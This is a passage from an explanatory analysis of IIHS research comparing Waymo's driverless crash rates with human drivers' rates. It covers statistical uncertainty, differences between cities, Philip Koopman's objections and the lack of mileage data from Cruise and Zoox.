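| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side or angle impact | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Struck from behind by one other vehicle | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
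| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | not given |

The overall crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' (interval: 60% to 75%). The figures for cyclists are compatible with anything from a large improvement to a rate more than three times as high.

These intervals cover only the chance variation in the number of crashes, not the judgement about which crashes to count. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo crashes, 39 of which they marked as only "maybe" reportable but included to be cautious. Counting only the other 25 would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human one, while counting all 372 crashes from driverless operation, however slight, would put it about 83% above. The second comparison would be unfair, because human drivers do not call the police about very minor damage. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs that the police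 had been involved, and found them in 68% of the crashes they called reportable but only 16% of those they did not.

The mix of cities makes little difference to the result, even though Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where human crash rates are highest. Applying each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there gives 192 expected crashes, so Waymo's 64 are 67% fewer. Differences within cities are harder to correct. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes, but nobody had published the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this. The injury comparison is also biased, because 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside who could be injured.

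All this evidence dates from after deployment. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and in San Francisco in 2022. Through the end of 2022, the study's data include only about 850,000 driverless miles and one police-reportable crash. Human drivers would be expected to have about 3.5 such crashes over that distance, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have a 13% chance of having one or none. So two years after the Phoenix launch, the driverless record did not yet establish at 95% confidence that the cars crashed less often than human drivers, even for the most common kinds of crash. The decision to launch must have rested on supervised driving, simulation and engineering review.

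The later record shows that the decision turned out well for common crashes, but not that Waymo had a valid bound beforehand, since a developer with a poor method may also release a safe car. Regulators could learn more about a company's method by comparing the collision rates it predicted before each release with the rates that followed. Zhao and colleagues suggested a similar check for forecasts based on driver interventions.

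### Koopman's objections and the replies

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, disputes the broad safety claims people base on such comparisons. He objects that the software keeps changing, that results from a few cities may not apply to new ones, that the human baseline is weak, and that the mileage is too small to support firm conclusions about deaths.

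Changing software matters less for common crashes than it might seem. Teoh and colleagues note that earlier studies found crash reductions of 64% for Google's cars, when test drivers still supervised them, and 55% for Waymo's. They take this consistency as a sign that the company has maintained its safety as the technology developed, though the studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough. A large fleet can also test each version separately. If Waymo had replaced its software every month in 2024, each version would have driven about 3.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had 13 or 14 police-reportable crashes over that distance, while Waymo averaged about four. A version as crash-prone as human drivers would have had four or fewer only 0.3% of the time. Waymo would have had this evidence only after carrying the public with the new version for a month.

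The objection about new cities is stronger. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human rate by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. If the Phoenix reduction had held in San Francisco, Waymo would have had about 9 crashes there, but it had 25. Part of the difference may come from the comparison group, because the San Francisco figures for human drivers include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. In Austin, Waymo had 2 crashes in 555,000 miles, about the same rate as human drivers. With so few crashes, the true rate there could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times that rate.

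Teoh and colleagues agree with Koopman on this point, warning that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies. IIHS president David Harkey likewise calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

The disagreement over the baseline is partly about which question to ask. Teoh and colleagues accept that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a vehicle "safe", and that their human average includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. They defend the average as a simple measure of how people actually drive. This seems the right comparison for someone deciding whether to replace ordinary car trips with robotaxi trips, but it does not show whether a vehicle meets the British or UN standard of a careful, competent driver. Waymo's ratio would rise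 from 0.32 to 0.64 if careful drivers crashed half as often as the average, and to 0.96, almost no advantage, if they crashed a third as often.

Waymo's mileage falls furthest short for fatal crashes. Human drivers in the study were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.1 in Waymo's 50 million miles and would have none a third of the time. Waymo had none, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Lowering the bound to the human rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's mileage has grown quickly since 2024, so it can reach such totals, but only by combining miles from many software versions. At Waymo's 2024 pace, a single version would need more than three years.

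Waymo said that the IIHS data confirmed its own earlier finding of 79% fewer injury crashes over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The two analyses cover largely the same driving, so they support each other less than results from separate fleets would. Their agreement still suggests that the reduction does not depend on one particular way of matching human and automated crash reports.

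A large reduction in injury crashes also makes a large increase in deaths less likely, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But this argument assumes a relationship between injuries and deaths. Human drivers in the study were involved in one fatal crash for about every 68 that caused only injuries. If that proportion held for Waymo, its 14 injury crashes would correspond to about 0.2 fatal ones, compared with the 1.1 expected at the human rate. An automated system may have rare failures that people do not, such as driving on after trapping a pedestrian, and the human proportion would then be misleading.

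Even this limited analysis is possible only for Waymo, because it voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox vehicles, most of them with a human supervisor, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company without its mileage. Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the federal government require every company to report its miles by month, location and type of supervision. Until it does, nobody outside Zoox can calculate the crash rate of its robotaxis, although the company may now add 2,500 of them a year.
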